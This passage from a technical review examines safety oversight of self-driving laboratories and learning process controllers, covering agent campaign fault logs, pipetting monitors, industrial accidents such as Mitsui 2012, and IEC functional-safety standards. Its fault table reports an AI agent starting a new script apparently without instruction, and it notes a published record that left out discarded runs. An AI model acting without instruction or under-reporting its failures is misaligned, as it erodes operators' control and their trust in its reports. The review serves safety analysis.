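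RoBridge does not run any chemistry without that signature. It also blocks a new campaign while another is active or while someone is working on the machine. Each error message gives the conditions for a valid request, so the agent can often correct itself. RoBridge also publishes the hardware's real limits. For instance, the operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the lamp had only five settings, and the agent planned its experiments around those.

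The signature describes the deck at one moment. Solutions can run out or degrade afterwards, and RoBridge would still treat the deck as certified.

### When the robot may restart itself

The robot's own software recovers from the device errors it recognizes, so only faults that nobody planned for reach RoBridge. RoBridge still restarts the campaign by default, unless the fault would happen again, as with an impossible recipe or a programming mistake.

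If the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person has to intervene. Two faults count as the same if the same device reports the same type of error, even if the volumes or times in the messages differ. The count clears only after a successful run or when a person takes responsibility for the deck, so restarting the server does not clear it. The interrupted experiment is lost, and the agent has to submit it again.

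In the British regulator's terms, RoBridge treats the first fault like an interlock, which resets itself, and the second like a trip, which waits for a person. Restarting automatically after the first fault is reasonable if a sensor has briefly lost its connection, but less so if there is a leak, which might first show up as the same lost connection. The reactor handles slugs of 0.65 millilitres, so one mistaken restart would probably do little harm. A laboratory heating several litres should instead restart automatically only after faults known to be harmless.

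By default, RoBridge also flags a run as late only after it has taken five times as long as usual, which is more than four hours for a 50-minute experiment. This avoids false alarms, but a laboratory with a hazardous reaction would need a separate, much faster alarm.

### Five days of faults

The campaign ran from 24 to 29 July 2026. Its aim was to improve a reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. The best yield rose from 30% in the first six experiments to 58.8%, while the operator, the agent and a technician dealt with a series of faults.

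| Run | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R0042–R0043 | The NMR settings were wrong | The operator had them corrected and started again |
| R0044 | The yield was zero | The operator asked the agent to check the raw spectrum; it found no product peak and the zero stood |
| R0060 | The NMR peak was too broad to pass the quality check | The program stopped; the operator chose to repeat the run, which then passed |
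| After R0062 | The optimizer took too long to reply | The agent wrote a new script and started it, apparently without a new instruction |
| R0063–R0064 | The peak was too broad twice | The agent advised against a third attempt; the operator asked for one, and it passed |
| R0068 | The analysis software crashed | The program stopped; the operator told the agent to retry after such errors |
| R0070–R0073 | Three of four yields were zero | The program carried on |
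| R0074 | The run failed before analysis | The program stopped, and a technician prepared the robot afresh |
| R0080 | The robot became unreachable | The operator told the agent to stop checking; no result ever arrived |

The quality check on the NMR peak was useful because it rejected misleadingly low yields. R0060 gave an apparent yield of 25%, and the repeat under identical conditions gave 48.5%. R0063 and R0064 gave 27% and 26% before the third attempt gave 45%. If the program had accepted the low figures, the optimizer might have abandoned what turned out to be a productive region.

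Repeating a run until it passes, however, risks accepting an outlier. The two rejected readings agreed closely with each other, so the one that passed could have been the outlier. A second passing run at the same settings would have helped settle this. The agent recommended such repeats, but the final record contains none.

To detect a broken instrument, the program was set to stop after five zero yields in a row. From R0069 onwards the yields were 54.5%, 0, 0, 45.8% and 0, so the longest run of zeros was two. A rule that stopped the campaign after three zeros in any five runs would have stopped it at R0073. The technician eventually told the operator to discard everything from R0068 on. The next campaign's name refers to refilled stocks, which suggests that the old solutions caused the problem. The setup on record when the campaign began was dated 23 July, four days before these runs.

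In R0080, when the connection failed, the agent could stop its own monitoring program but could not check on the robot or stop it. Remote supervision therefore needs a stop that works locally and someone close enough to use it.

### Which runs count

The published record lists 23 experiments and mentions seven others that it omits. But the runs are numbered R0044 to R0080, so there were 37, and 14 are unlisted. The transcript explains most of the difference, since the technician's instruction alone removed seven.

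The number of discarded runs affects the comparison with an earlier, human-directed campaign on the same robot. Möller and colleagues calculate that the agent's campaign cost €203, including the language model, against €233 for the human-directed one. Each experiment used €4.26 of consumables, so adding the seven acknowledged runs would eliminate the saving, and adding all 14 would make the agent's campaign about 13% more expensive. The agent's campaign also recorded only two zero yields, against 27 in the other, but the discarded runs included three more. The human-directed campaign may have had uncounted failures too. It ran for 50 experiments and reached a higher yield, 70.9%, in the 29th.

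Discarding suspect data was right for the optimizer, but the discarded runs are the most useful ones for judging the laboratory's reliability.

### A missing measurement recorded as a bad one

In the second physical test, the agent used the RAISE platform, which mixes liquids, photographs a droplet and measures the angle at which the droplet meets a surface. The agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met the surface at 65°. Its program recorded every failure as 180°, the worst possible result.

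The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The program recorded a false value of 180° for it, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. The operator then told the agent about the limit, and the search moved to mixtures with more ethanol, which gave better results. Two measurements of these mixtures failed because a backlight had shifted slightly and the software could not trace the droplet's outline. The program recorded those as 180° as well.

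Suppose one mixture measures 69° and a neighbouring mixture is falsely recorded as 180°. A model that weights both equally will predict about 124° halfway between them, so the optimizer will test mixtures elsewhere. The agent noticed this problem when it reviewed the results. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 genuine measurements and changed the program to retry failed measurements and leave them out if they kept failing. The best angle eventually reached was 67.8°.

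The agent fixed the bookkeeping without knowing about the backlight problem. The experimentalist found that problem, and nobody told the agent about it during the campaign. The stopping rule was also too lax, because one reading within 1° of the target would have ended the search, although three readings of the same mixture differed by up to 2.2°.

### Pipetting errors that look like chemistry

A pipetting error can be harder to notice than a false 180°, which looks odd, because it can produce an ordinary number. Suppose a recipe would yield 60%, but the robot leaves a quarter of the catalyst in the pipette tip and the yield drops to 45%. The optimizer records 45% for the full dose and uses that result to choose later experiments, which move away from a good recipe.

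Expensive pipetting robots detect many errors by measuring pressure inside the tip. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no such sensor. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) added two external checks to the OT-2.

The first check takes place before the run, when a language model checks the robot's program against 22 rules for particular types of experiment. One rule, for example, requires a fresh tip before the robot touches a control sample that should contain no DNA. A program can break this rule and still run without an error message. Using the rules, five language models each found all 13 mistakes planted in a set of 24 programs and raised one to three false alarms. They also found all the mistakes without the written rules, but raised three to eight false alarms. Simple pattern matching without a language model missed five mistakes.

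The second check uses a camera to take four pictures of the pipette tip during the run, as the robot draws up and dispenses the liquid. A statistical model trained only on normal pipetting scores how unusual the sequence looks. On recorded data, the check detected 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells (the small compartments that hold the samples). It detected 5 of 6 cases in which the robot dispensed nothing, but only 1 of 6 air bubbles. When a quarter of the liquid stayed in the tip, it detected one case in three.

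That false-alarm rate would be unworkable if the model could stop the robot by itself. On a 96-well plate with one real failure, the model would flag about 57 good wells. AEGIS therefore recalibrates the model at the start of each run and uses it only to choose which wells to send to a second model, which interprets images. Only the second model can pause the robot. Setty and colleagues tested this arrangement on a real OT-2, with five runs for each fault.

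| Planted fault | Second model sees suspicious wells only | Second model sees every well |
|---|---|---|
| Some liquid left in the tip, red dye | 3 of 5 caught | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip fitted | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

The result for water matters most for a chemistry laboratory, because many reagents are colourless. A better camera would help only partly, since a clear liquid in a clear tip has little contrast from the side. Setty and colleagues propose photographing the plate from above after the run. Weighing the plate is another option, because 50 microlitres of missing water weighs 50 milligrams whatever its colour.

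AEGIS also sets its thresholds from the first six wells of each run, which it assumes are normal. If a worn seal makes the robot deliver too little liquid starting with the first well, the thresholds will be based on faulty deliveries. The robot takes about 13 seconds to halt after a failure. In the tests it discarded the tip after each well, but a robot that uses one tip for several wells could contaminate the next well before it stops.

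### Practising on simulated accidents

Software that recognizes accidents needs examples of them, and real ones are rare and dangerous to stage. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, created them in a simulated chemistry laboratory, at three levels:

- They added errors to the robot arm's position or made its gripper fail.
- They changed physical properties such as friction, mass and viscosity, so that objects slipped.
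- They skipped or reversed steps, or substituted the wrong object, such as a different reagent.

The result was more than 20,000 recorded movements, both normal and faulty, with 11 types of failure in five groups: perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety. Wang and colleagues then tested whether image-reading models could detect a failure, identify the frame where it occurred, and rate its severity on a four-step scale from minor to catastrophic.

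| Model | Failure detected correctly | Right frame | Right severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 16% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 16% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60% | 6% | 48% |
| LabRobFail's own model | 91% | 77% | 83% |

The general-purpose models detected failures little better than random guessing would on evenly split cases, though newer ones may do better. The specialized model is a version of Qwen3-VL trained on the simulated failures. When it supervised a robot's control software, the share of tasks completed rose by 4 to 16 percentage points.

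The figures in the table come from environments that the specialized model had seen in training, with faults from the same generator. A real laboratory has wet glass, changing light and faults that nobody thought to program. The model also misclassified severity in about one case in six. This matters because a supervisor that classifies a critical fault as recoverable may let the robot continue.

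These results also help in judging written safety tests such as LabSafety Bench, which the *Safe-SDL* proposal cites. When a question names the chemicals and describes the scene, a good answer shows that the model knows the danger. A poor score is a good reason to keep a model away from the equipment, but a high score doesn't show that the model would notice a gripper holding the wrong bottle, or that the robot would then stop in time.

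### Rescue by remote control

When a robot drops a vial and stops, someone has to pick it up. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person could do this without entering the room. Six people with little experience of remote control steered a robot arm using a 3D mouse, a knob they could push, tilt and twist. A camera on the arm's wrist showed them the workspace.

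They faced three staged faults. In the first, the arm had stopped halfway through moving a vial, and they had to finish the move. In the second, a vial holder was missing, and they had to find it and put it back. In the third and hardest, a vial had fallen over, and they had to tilt the arm, grasp the vial and return it to its holder.

The experiment compared two ways of using the mouse. In one, the knob controlled all six directions of movement and rotation. In the other, separate keys controlled two of the rotations, so that people were less likely to twist the arm by accident. Over 86 attempts, the success rate was 70.5% with the knob alone and 80.4% with the keys. The gap was widest for the fallen vial, at 22 percentage points. Successful rescues were 25.6 seconds faster on average with the keys.

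The time saving is better supported than the overall difference in success, which could easily be due to chance with so few attempts. Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.031 for the time saving, which a test of this kind can reach with six people only if all six were faster with the keys.

An attempt counted as a failure if the arm hit something, pressed too hard, overreached or left its permitted area. Even with the better controls, about one rescue in five failed in one of these ways. In a laboratory full of glassware, such a failure could turn a dropped vial into a spill.

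Practice helped a great deal in a separate task, in which eight people had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, but everyone succeeded by the sixth. A laboratory that runs smoothly gives its staff few chances to practise, so the person who answers a call at night may be making a first attempt. Regular drills would be a cheap way to give staff that practice.

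Remote rescue is also slow compared with how quickly many chemical hazards develop. Before participants had seen a recommended route, successful attempts at the alignment task took 77 seconds on average. The heated vessel in the safety-filter example could pass its limit in about 90 seconds. A remote operator can therefore clean up after the automatic protection has made the equipment safe, but can't replace that protection.

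In a final demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, throw away sharp waste and tidy the glassware. This method would keep people away from a real spill, but it needs a working arm and connection, and the connection failed in the July campaign.

### Accidents without a register

None of these four projects reports an injury, a fire or a chemical release. This is weak evidence of safety, because three studied staged or simulated faults and the fourth covered two short campaigns with small volumes of liquid.

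There appears to be no public register of accidents or near misses in self-driving laboratories. The number of accidents and the hours of operation are both unknown, so nobody can calculate an accident rate. A university may also log an accident in its ordinary safety records without noting that software had chosen the experiment. The absence of well-known accidents could mean that these laboratories are safe, that there are still few of them, or that their accidents are not made public.

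Much of the data needed for a register already exists. RoBridge logs every change in the robot's state, along with who or what made it, and each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so later edits are detectable. The log covers automatic restarts as well as human decisions. Laboratories could use such logs to publish yearly counts of operating hours, runs started and discarded, automatic restarts, and calls for a technician. As with the ENEOS column, these counts would reveal a problem much sooner than accidents would. They should come straight from the log, because a summary written afterwards can leave runs out, as the one for the July campaign did.

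## The 2012 Mitsui explosion and the limits of human override

Plans for overseeing a self-optimizing controller nearly always assume that a person can safely take over. A 2012 explosion at Mitsui Chemicals' Iwakuni-Ohtake Works in Japan calls that assumption into question, although no learning controller was involved. An automatic shutdown had safely stopped a chemical reactor, but an operator overrode it to cool the reactor faster, and the reactor burst 95 minutes later. Mitsui Chemicals' *Resorcinol Plant Accident Investigation Committee Report* (2013) reconstructs the night in detail.

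### From safe shutdown to explosion

The plant made resorcinol, an ingredient of tyre adhesives. In one step, air bubbled for about 40 hours through a 288-cubic-metre reactor at 96 °C and turned an oily raw material into organic peroxides. These peroxides give off heat as they decompose, and they decompose faster as they get warmer. Cooling coils removed the heat, but only from the lower half of the vessel. The rising gas stirred the whole reactor, which kept the liquid above the coils cool.

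On the evening of 21 April, a fault cut off the site's steam, and every plant that used it had to stop. The batch was 36 hours old. At 23:32 staff triggered the emergency shutdown, and the interlock replaced the air with nitrogen and switched the coils from circulating water to an emergency supply. The nitrogen ended the oxidation, prevented an explosive mixture from forming and kept the liquid stirred.

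At first the temperature did not fall. The operator found that the emergency water pressure was low and had the utilities plant raise it. Cooling then began, but by 0:40 the temperature had dropped only from 97.7 to 96.1 °C. From experience with finishing normal batches, the operator expected circulating water to work faster. Restoring it required releasing the interlock, and the release also shut off the nitrogen.

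| Time | In the reactor | What the operator saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | Circulating water returns and stirring stops | Released the interlock without noticing that the nitrogen had stopped |
| From 0:44 | The lower liquid cools while the upper liquid warms | Watched a thermometer near the coils, which showed the temperature falling |
| 1:33–1:38 | The upper liquid reaches 104 °C | Took the high-temperature alarm to be about the gas above the liquid, and added water |
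| 1:45 | The upper liquid is still warming | Realized that the nitrogen was off, and began checking oxygen and pressure, which looked normal |
| 1:59 | Temperature and pressure are rising | Began preparing the air compressor, the routine way to stir the reactor |
| 2:11 | The pressure is above normal | Started the compressor, then opened a pressure valve by hand |
| 2:15 | The reactor bursts | |

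The explosion killed one employee and injured 25 people, 14 of them local residents. It also damaged 999 buildings outside the site, and the fire burned for about 15 hours. A second explosion at 8:05 hurt nobody, which the committee credits to how people on site had handled the emergency.

### How much time there was

The committee had samples of the liquid heated in an insulated vessel and fitted a formula to the results:

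ln(dT/dt) = 45.808 − 17,831/T

An uncooled layer runs away in roughly T² / (17,831 · dT/dt) minutes, where T is the temperature in kelvins and dT/dt is the warming rate in degrees per minute.

| Temperature | Warming without cooling | Time until runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0.6 °C an hour | 13 hours |
| 96 °C | 5 °C an hour | 93 minutes |
| 104 °C | 14 °C an hour | 35 minutes |
| 120 °C | 94 °C an hour | 6 minutes |
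| 150 °C | 39 °C a minute | 15 seconds |

These estimates agree well with the accident. Before the explosion, the company had assumed from a less sensitive test that sudden heating began only at about 150 °C, so an alarm at 104 °C would have seemed to leave a wide margin.

The operator had about 42 minutes after that alarm. By Kenexis's figures, a plant needs to allow only about 20 minutes to count an operator's response as a protective layer. But it took 12 minutes to discover that the stirring had stopped, 14 to check the reactor and choose a response, and 12 to get the compressor running, which left four minutes. The time allowed for an operator's response therefore has to cover a wrong first diagnosis. An alarm on the nitrogen flow would have sounded at 0:40, with 95 minutes left.

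### Why the operator released the interlock

The operator was right that the cooling was slow. The temperature was falling while the nitrogen flowed, but at that rate the reactor would have needed more than seven hours to reach 80 °C, the temperature that the committee later chose as safe. However, the manual gave no target temperature or cooling rate, so the operator could not tell whether slow cooling was dangerous.

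Mitsui Chemicals lists other reasons why the interlock was easy to release and the effect hard to notice. The manual did not specify when the reactor was stable enough for a release, and the operator did not follow the release procedure. The main screen showed temperatures only as numbers, which made trends hard to see, and did not show the nitrogen flow at all. Neither the manual nor the training material mentioned that releasing the interlock stopped the nitrogen. The operator knew this but did not think of it at the time. The X-15 pilot Michael Adams likewise had to remember a step while dealing with several malfunctions.

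The automatic interlock could not correct the mistake either, because the only thermometer that could trigger it was in the lower part of the reactor, where the temperature was falling.

The committee also found deeper causes, including poor risk assessment, the failure of experienced staff to pass on their skills, and disregard for rules. Earlier reviews of changes to the plant's operating conditions had missed the weaknesses in the emergency shutdown.

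The best remedies work even if the operator forgets a step. Nitrogen keeps flowing after staff release the interlock, and an alarm sounds if the stirring gas stops. The cooling coils extend to the surface of the liquid, and any one of four thermometers can trigger the interlock. Staff may release it only at 80 °C or below, with oxygen at 1% or less, after completing a checklist and getting the chief's confirmation. The table shows why the limit is 80 °C. Even if cooling and stirring both failed at that temperature, staff would have about half a day to respond. But an operator who has skipped one procedure may skip a checklist too, so an interlock that could not be released until the reactor met both conditions would be safer.

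### What French accident records show

The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* reviews 325 accidents up to the end of 2012. It covers the part of an automated system that turns measurements into commands, in which it includes the people in the control room. In 50 cases, automation was missing or incomplete. Of the other 275, the review attributes 173 to errors in human monitoring and 102 to failures of hardware or software.

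The figure of 173 makes operators look worse than they were. Half of the monitoring errors were failures to perceive something, and in nearly 80% of those, or about 40% of all monitoring errors, the main problem was that the necessary information was unavailable. More than a quarter of the monitoring errors were misinterpretations, like mistaking the hot liquid at Mitsui for hot gas. Bad decisions and mistakes in carrying out good ones were less common.

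Most monitoring errors were failures to act or to act in time, so the Mitsui override was unusual, but it was not unique. In 2005, a worker at a French deep-freezing plant, who was certified to work on such equipment, switched to manual control to speed up de-icing. The worker turned off the condenser's cooling fans, the pressure rose, and 30 kg of ammonia escaped.

More than half of the accidents in the database happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. A person who takes over from a failed controller will usually be working in such conditions. The database doesn't measure how reliable operators are, because it leaves out the accidents that someone prevented.

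### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is hard for people to take over from an automated system. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the system and step in when it fails. But manual skills fade without practice. Someone who has only been watching also lacks the detailed, current picture of the process that comes from controlling it, and needs time to build one. Stepping in usually takes more skill than routine control, because something has already gone wrong. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

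A review by the French Ministry of Ecology cites a 1997 study that supports part of this. Operators noticed faults in an automated system 70% of the time if it had been erratic, but only 40% of the time if it had been consistently reliable. The review also cites a British survey of 107 automated sites, which found that 23% had a specific programme to train control-room staff in control procedures and emergencies, and 3% had a training simulator.

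Operators of the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, for example, used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, or some 35,000 times a year. Anyone who joined the plant after the learned controller took over in 2022 may never have done this by hand. The controller's good record is a reason to trust it, but it also means the staff get less practice at taking over from it.

### Operators with AI advice

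Software that advises operators during a fault might make up for some of the lost practice. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested this with 47 people and a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI panel that named the cause of a fault, gave a shortened procedure and suggested a valve setting calculated by reinforcement learning. Every participant dealt with a broken pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling problem that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

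The people with AI advice reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. The group with AI advice scored lower on overall performance and on situational awareness (knowing what the process is doing and where it is heading). Some of these differences between group averages may be due to chance.

A larger experiment on the same simulator shows where the advice helped. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 87 participants in four groups, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Each group had one more kind of support than the one before.

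| Support added | Two simpler faults | Reactor fault with a flood of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms ranked by importance | Little difference | Fewer errors, but slower responses |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response to one fault | No clear benefit |
| AI advice | Faster reactions and recovery, better overall performance | No significant improvement in errors or outcomes |

The gains from AI on the simpler faults are unlikely to be due to chance, but the advice gave no clear benefit in the situation where operators would need it most. The benefit of ranking the alarms is less certain because its p-value was 0.034, and with about 30 measures compared, one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The two experiments share several researchers, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. Experienced operators might also do better or rely on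 the advice differently.

Abbas and colleagues treated the software's suggestions as the best available actions, so their experiment could not show whether people would notice bad ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) examines that question outside control rooms. It reports that when an AI assistant got worse partway through a task, people's performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered. Misleading advice lowered scores from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals.

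Distrusting advice in general did not solve the problem. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. Operators face the same difficulty with a controller that may have changed overnight, and a warning to be careful does not help them identify which of its commands to doubt.

### An intervention that worked

In June 2019 a pipe failed at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery and released propane mixed with extremely toxic hydrofluoric acid. The vapour caught fire at 4:02:06, according to *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit*, an early investigation update from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Thirty-one seconds later, the control-room operator activated a system that drained the acid into a separate drum. An explosion followed at 4:15.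 WHYY's *Faulty, old pipe caused PES refinery explosion* reports that the system moved most of the acid out of the unit and that the operator's quick action helped avoid a worse disaster.

This operator had far less time than the one at Mitsui but an easier decision. The fire was clearly an emergency, and the plant had a system built for such emergencies. A false alarm would probably have meant lost production but would not have removed any protection. At Mitsui, the operator had to work out what was wrong, and the override removed a protection that was working.

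Anyone should be able to start a protective action immediately, without asking permission, but releasing a protection should require measured safe conditions and a second person's agreement. The Yokkaichi operators, who phoned to ask whether they could stop the learned controller, had too little freedom to act. At Mitsui, the operator could release a protection too freely.

Switching off a learning controller may start a protective action or remove one, depending on how engineers connected it. If the heated tank's controller also runs a stirrer, switching it to manual could stop the stirrer and repeat the Mitsui mistake. The plant should separate the two functions so that an operator can take over the steam valve without affecting the stirring.

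### When the controller has changed since yesterday

An operator who has watched a frozen policy for a year can use that experience to recognize a fault. If the controller is retrained, each new version may make some of that experience outdated, and if it learns online, this can happen at any time. The operator then needs to know what has changed.

A French chemical plant had this problem in 2009 with ordinary software. When it replaced its process control system, nobody carried over the recommended salt water flow rate for a gas scrubber. The scrubber started at minimum flow, 2.5 kg of ammonia escaped, and someone outside the plant raised the alarm. A list comparing the old and new settings could have revealed the omission.

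If a controller changes every minute, nobody would read a full list of its changes. The plant could instead run yesterday's version and today's through a dozen standard situations and show the operator where their commands differ. For example, the comparison might show that at 85 °C today's version opens the steam valve 25%, while yesterday's opened it 10%. The operator would then have a reason to look more closely before the tank gets that hot.

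The operator also needs to know which limits are in force and which equipment each protection covers. In another French case, from 2007, a chemical plant had modified two compactors so that each could feed several storage tanks, but the pressure protection still acted on only one of the compactors. When a tank's safety disc burst, the other compactor kept feeding the tank for an hour. The operators trusted a faulty scale that showed 132 tonnes in a tank with room for 150, and ignored repeated pressure alarms. About 800 kg of zirconium tetrachloride escaped.

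A fallback needs to be tested from the conditions the controller reaches, because rules that work well at 80 °C may fail if they take over at 92 °C. Using the fallback regularly is even better, as in BCOOLER's trial, where the old rules ran the plant every other day. If operators ran the plant by hand during some of those periods, they would also keep their skills. If a learned controller saves 10% of a plant's energy, switching it off for one shift in 20 would reduce the saving by only half a percentage point.

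Finally, the operator needs enough time to act, and a plant can measure how much by staging faults on a simulator. It should not tell the staff what is wrong, and should time them from the first alarm to their first effective action. The slowest attempts matter more than the average. If one person in ten needs 25 minutes and only 20 are available, the plant should not rely on the operator to prevent the accident.

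The drill may have to be repeated after the controller changes, even if staff respond as quickly as before. If the heated tank warms by 1 °C a minute after a fault and its limit is 95 °C, an operator has 15 minutes to respond when the setpoint is 80 °C. If an optimizer raises the setpoint to 85 °C, the operator has only 10 minutes.

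## Functional safety standards and controllers that learn

A plant's safety case is its documented argument that the protection is good enough, and it rests on assumptions such as how long an operator has to act. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes how to build a safety case in IEC 61508, a general standard, and IEC 61511, which applies the same ideas to process plants. Both standards treat a change as an event with a date and a person who requested it, but a controller that learns online changes continually, without anyone requesting each change.

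### From a hazard to a safety case

Manufacturers mainly use IEC 61508 to develop and certify equipment, while plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to combine that equipment into working systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the 16 phases of a safety system's life, from first concept to scrapping.

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 6 bar and could burst well above 10 bar. Engineers first consider the reactor and its ordinary controls without any safety systems. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), designers, operators and maintenance staff go through deviations such as "more pressure" and ask what could cause each one and what would follow. They then compare the risk with what the company or regulator accepts. If the unprotected reactor would burst once in ten years and the target is once in 100,000 years, the protection must reduce the risk by a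 factor of 10,000.

The team divides that factor among the layers of protection and gives each safety instrumented function a SIL. A safety requirements specification records what each function must do and how reliably, and the plant must keep it up to date for the life of the system. After installation, validation tests check that the finished systems meet the specification. During operation, staff log failures and recalculate the reliability, and if it is lower than assumed, they test or replace parts more often. If the system is modified, the team returns to whichever phase the change affects.

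Failure probabilities describe random faults better than design mistakes, such as a programming error that causes the same failure every time. The SIL therefore also determines how strict the development must be. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers, gives these minimums:

| SIL | Who should assess the software | Evidence that the methods worked |
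|---|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person | Testing based on judgement, or field trials |
| 2 | An independent person or department | The same |
| 3 | An independent department or organization | Objective criteria, such as test coverage, where available |
| 4 | An independent organization | The most rigorous available, up to formal proof |

Novel technology is a reason to choose the more independent assessor.

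### One overpressure hazard, with and without learning

Suppose the reactor's pressure controller fails and overfills it once in ten years. The relief valve fails one time in a hundred, and the pressure rises too fast for anyone to count on an operator. A trip closes the feed at 8 bar. To meet the target, its probability of failure P must satisfy

0.1 × P × 0.01 ≤ 10⁻⁵, or P ≤ 0.01

If a part has λ hidden dangerous failures a year and staff test it every T years, the chance that it has failed when needed is about λT/2. With yearly tests, a pressure transmitter that has one such failure every 250 years on average contributes 0.002. If the logic contributes 0.0005 and the valve 0.0065, the trip's total is 0.009, which is just good enough.

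Now a learning controller takes over the pressure setpoint. It learns that yield rises with pressure, so it raises the pressure and reaches the trip point once every two years. P would have to fall to 0.002 to compensate.

The plant also lets the controller and the trip share one transmitter to save money. The small pipe that connects the transmitter to the reactor clogs slightly at high throughput, so the reading is too low. The optimizer therefore records extra yield at an apparently safe pressure and keeps returning to high throughput. Suppose one in five demands on the trip arises this way. In those cases, the trip gets the same low reading and does nothing.

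| Arrangement | Bursts per year | Expected once in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, separate transmitters | 0.1 × 0.009 × 0.01 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 111,000 years |
| Learning controller, separate transmitters | 0.5 × 0.009 × 0.01 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 years |
| Learning controller, shared transmitter | 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.009) × 0.01 = 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 970 years |

A better valve or better logic would hardly help in the last case, because the trip would still miss one demand in five. One in five is an assumption, but even missing one in 50 gives a burst every 6,900 years. An optimizer can make a demand and a bad reading coincide, because it looks for conditions that seem profitable, and a bad reading can make dangerous conditions seem profitable. The relief valve's figure may not hold either, because engineers size such a valve for a maximum flow, and an optimizer that raises throughput may exceed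 it.

In these calculations, the ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold risk reduction as a protective layer. If the plant claimed more, the control system would fall in the SIL 1 band, and the plant would have to build and manage it as a safety system. The control system cannot be credited with stopping an overpressure that it caused.

The learning controller therefore does not count as protection, and the calculation depends on how often it causes a demand on the safety system. The plant has to keep that rate low with limits that the learning software cannot change.

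### What IEC 61508's technique tables say about AI

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, and its annexes rate techniques at each SIL. A late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), contains these ratings:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
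| Safety bag: a separate monitor that checks whether the main computer's actions are safe | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Later accounts of the standard agree with the draft. *AI at work* (2021) gives the same SIL 1 rating for AI fault correction, and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that dynamic reconfiguration is undesired from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" after recording the reasons and getting the assessor's agreement.

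The ratings are also narrower than they look, because they come from a table about software architecture, much of which concerns tolerating faults. AI fault correction means software that works around a failure, and dynamic reconfiguration means rearranging the system after one. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the standard's description of AI, in which engineers can derive rules from the specification and check them against it. That description fits the expert systems of the 1990s better than it fits neural networks.

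*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* therefore argues that the ratings do not cover AI that is part of the control function, because such AI is a feature rather than a reaction to a fault. This is a reasonable reading of the table. But the paper also objects that AI fault correction would make a control system unpredictable, and that objection applies equally to a controller that keeps changing its own gains.

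The rules on modification are a more serious obstacle to online learning, because a safety function that updated itself every minute could not follow the required procedure. Under IEC's draft, software cannot be maintained as hardware can, only modified, and every modification needs an authorized request stating the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Developers then analyse the impact and document the new tests. The draft highly recommends re-testing the changed module at every SIL and revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and 4.

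The same draft does allow adjustable parameters. Developers have to show that the software is protected against unreasonable values, unauthorized changes and corrupted data, which gives them a basis for approving a range of values instead of a single one.

A third edition is in preparation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, lists the entries for AI and dynamic reconfiguration as under review for future editions. India has adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Lundteigen's text, revised in July 2026, is still based on the 2010 edition.

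### Where TR 5469 permits learning

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and to design safety functions. The ENEOS column and the Swiss proton accelerator both use AI in the second way.

The report then sorts applications by how closely the AI affects safety. The examples below apply its levels to the reactor.

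| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A neural network decides when to close the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making its decisions | A network looks for signs that the transmitter is clogging |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Learning software proposes the trip's logic, which engineers then fix |
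| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Software suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimizer changes how often the trip has to act |
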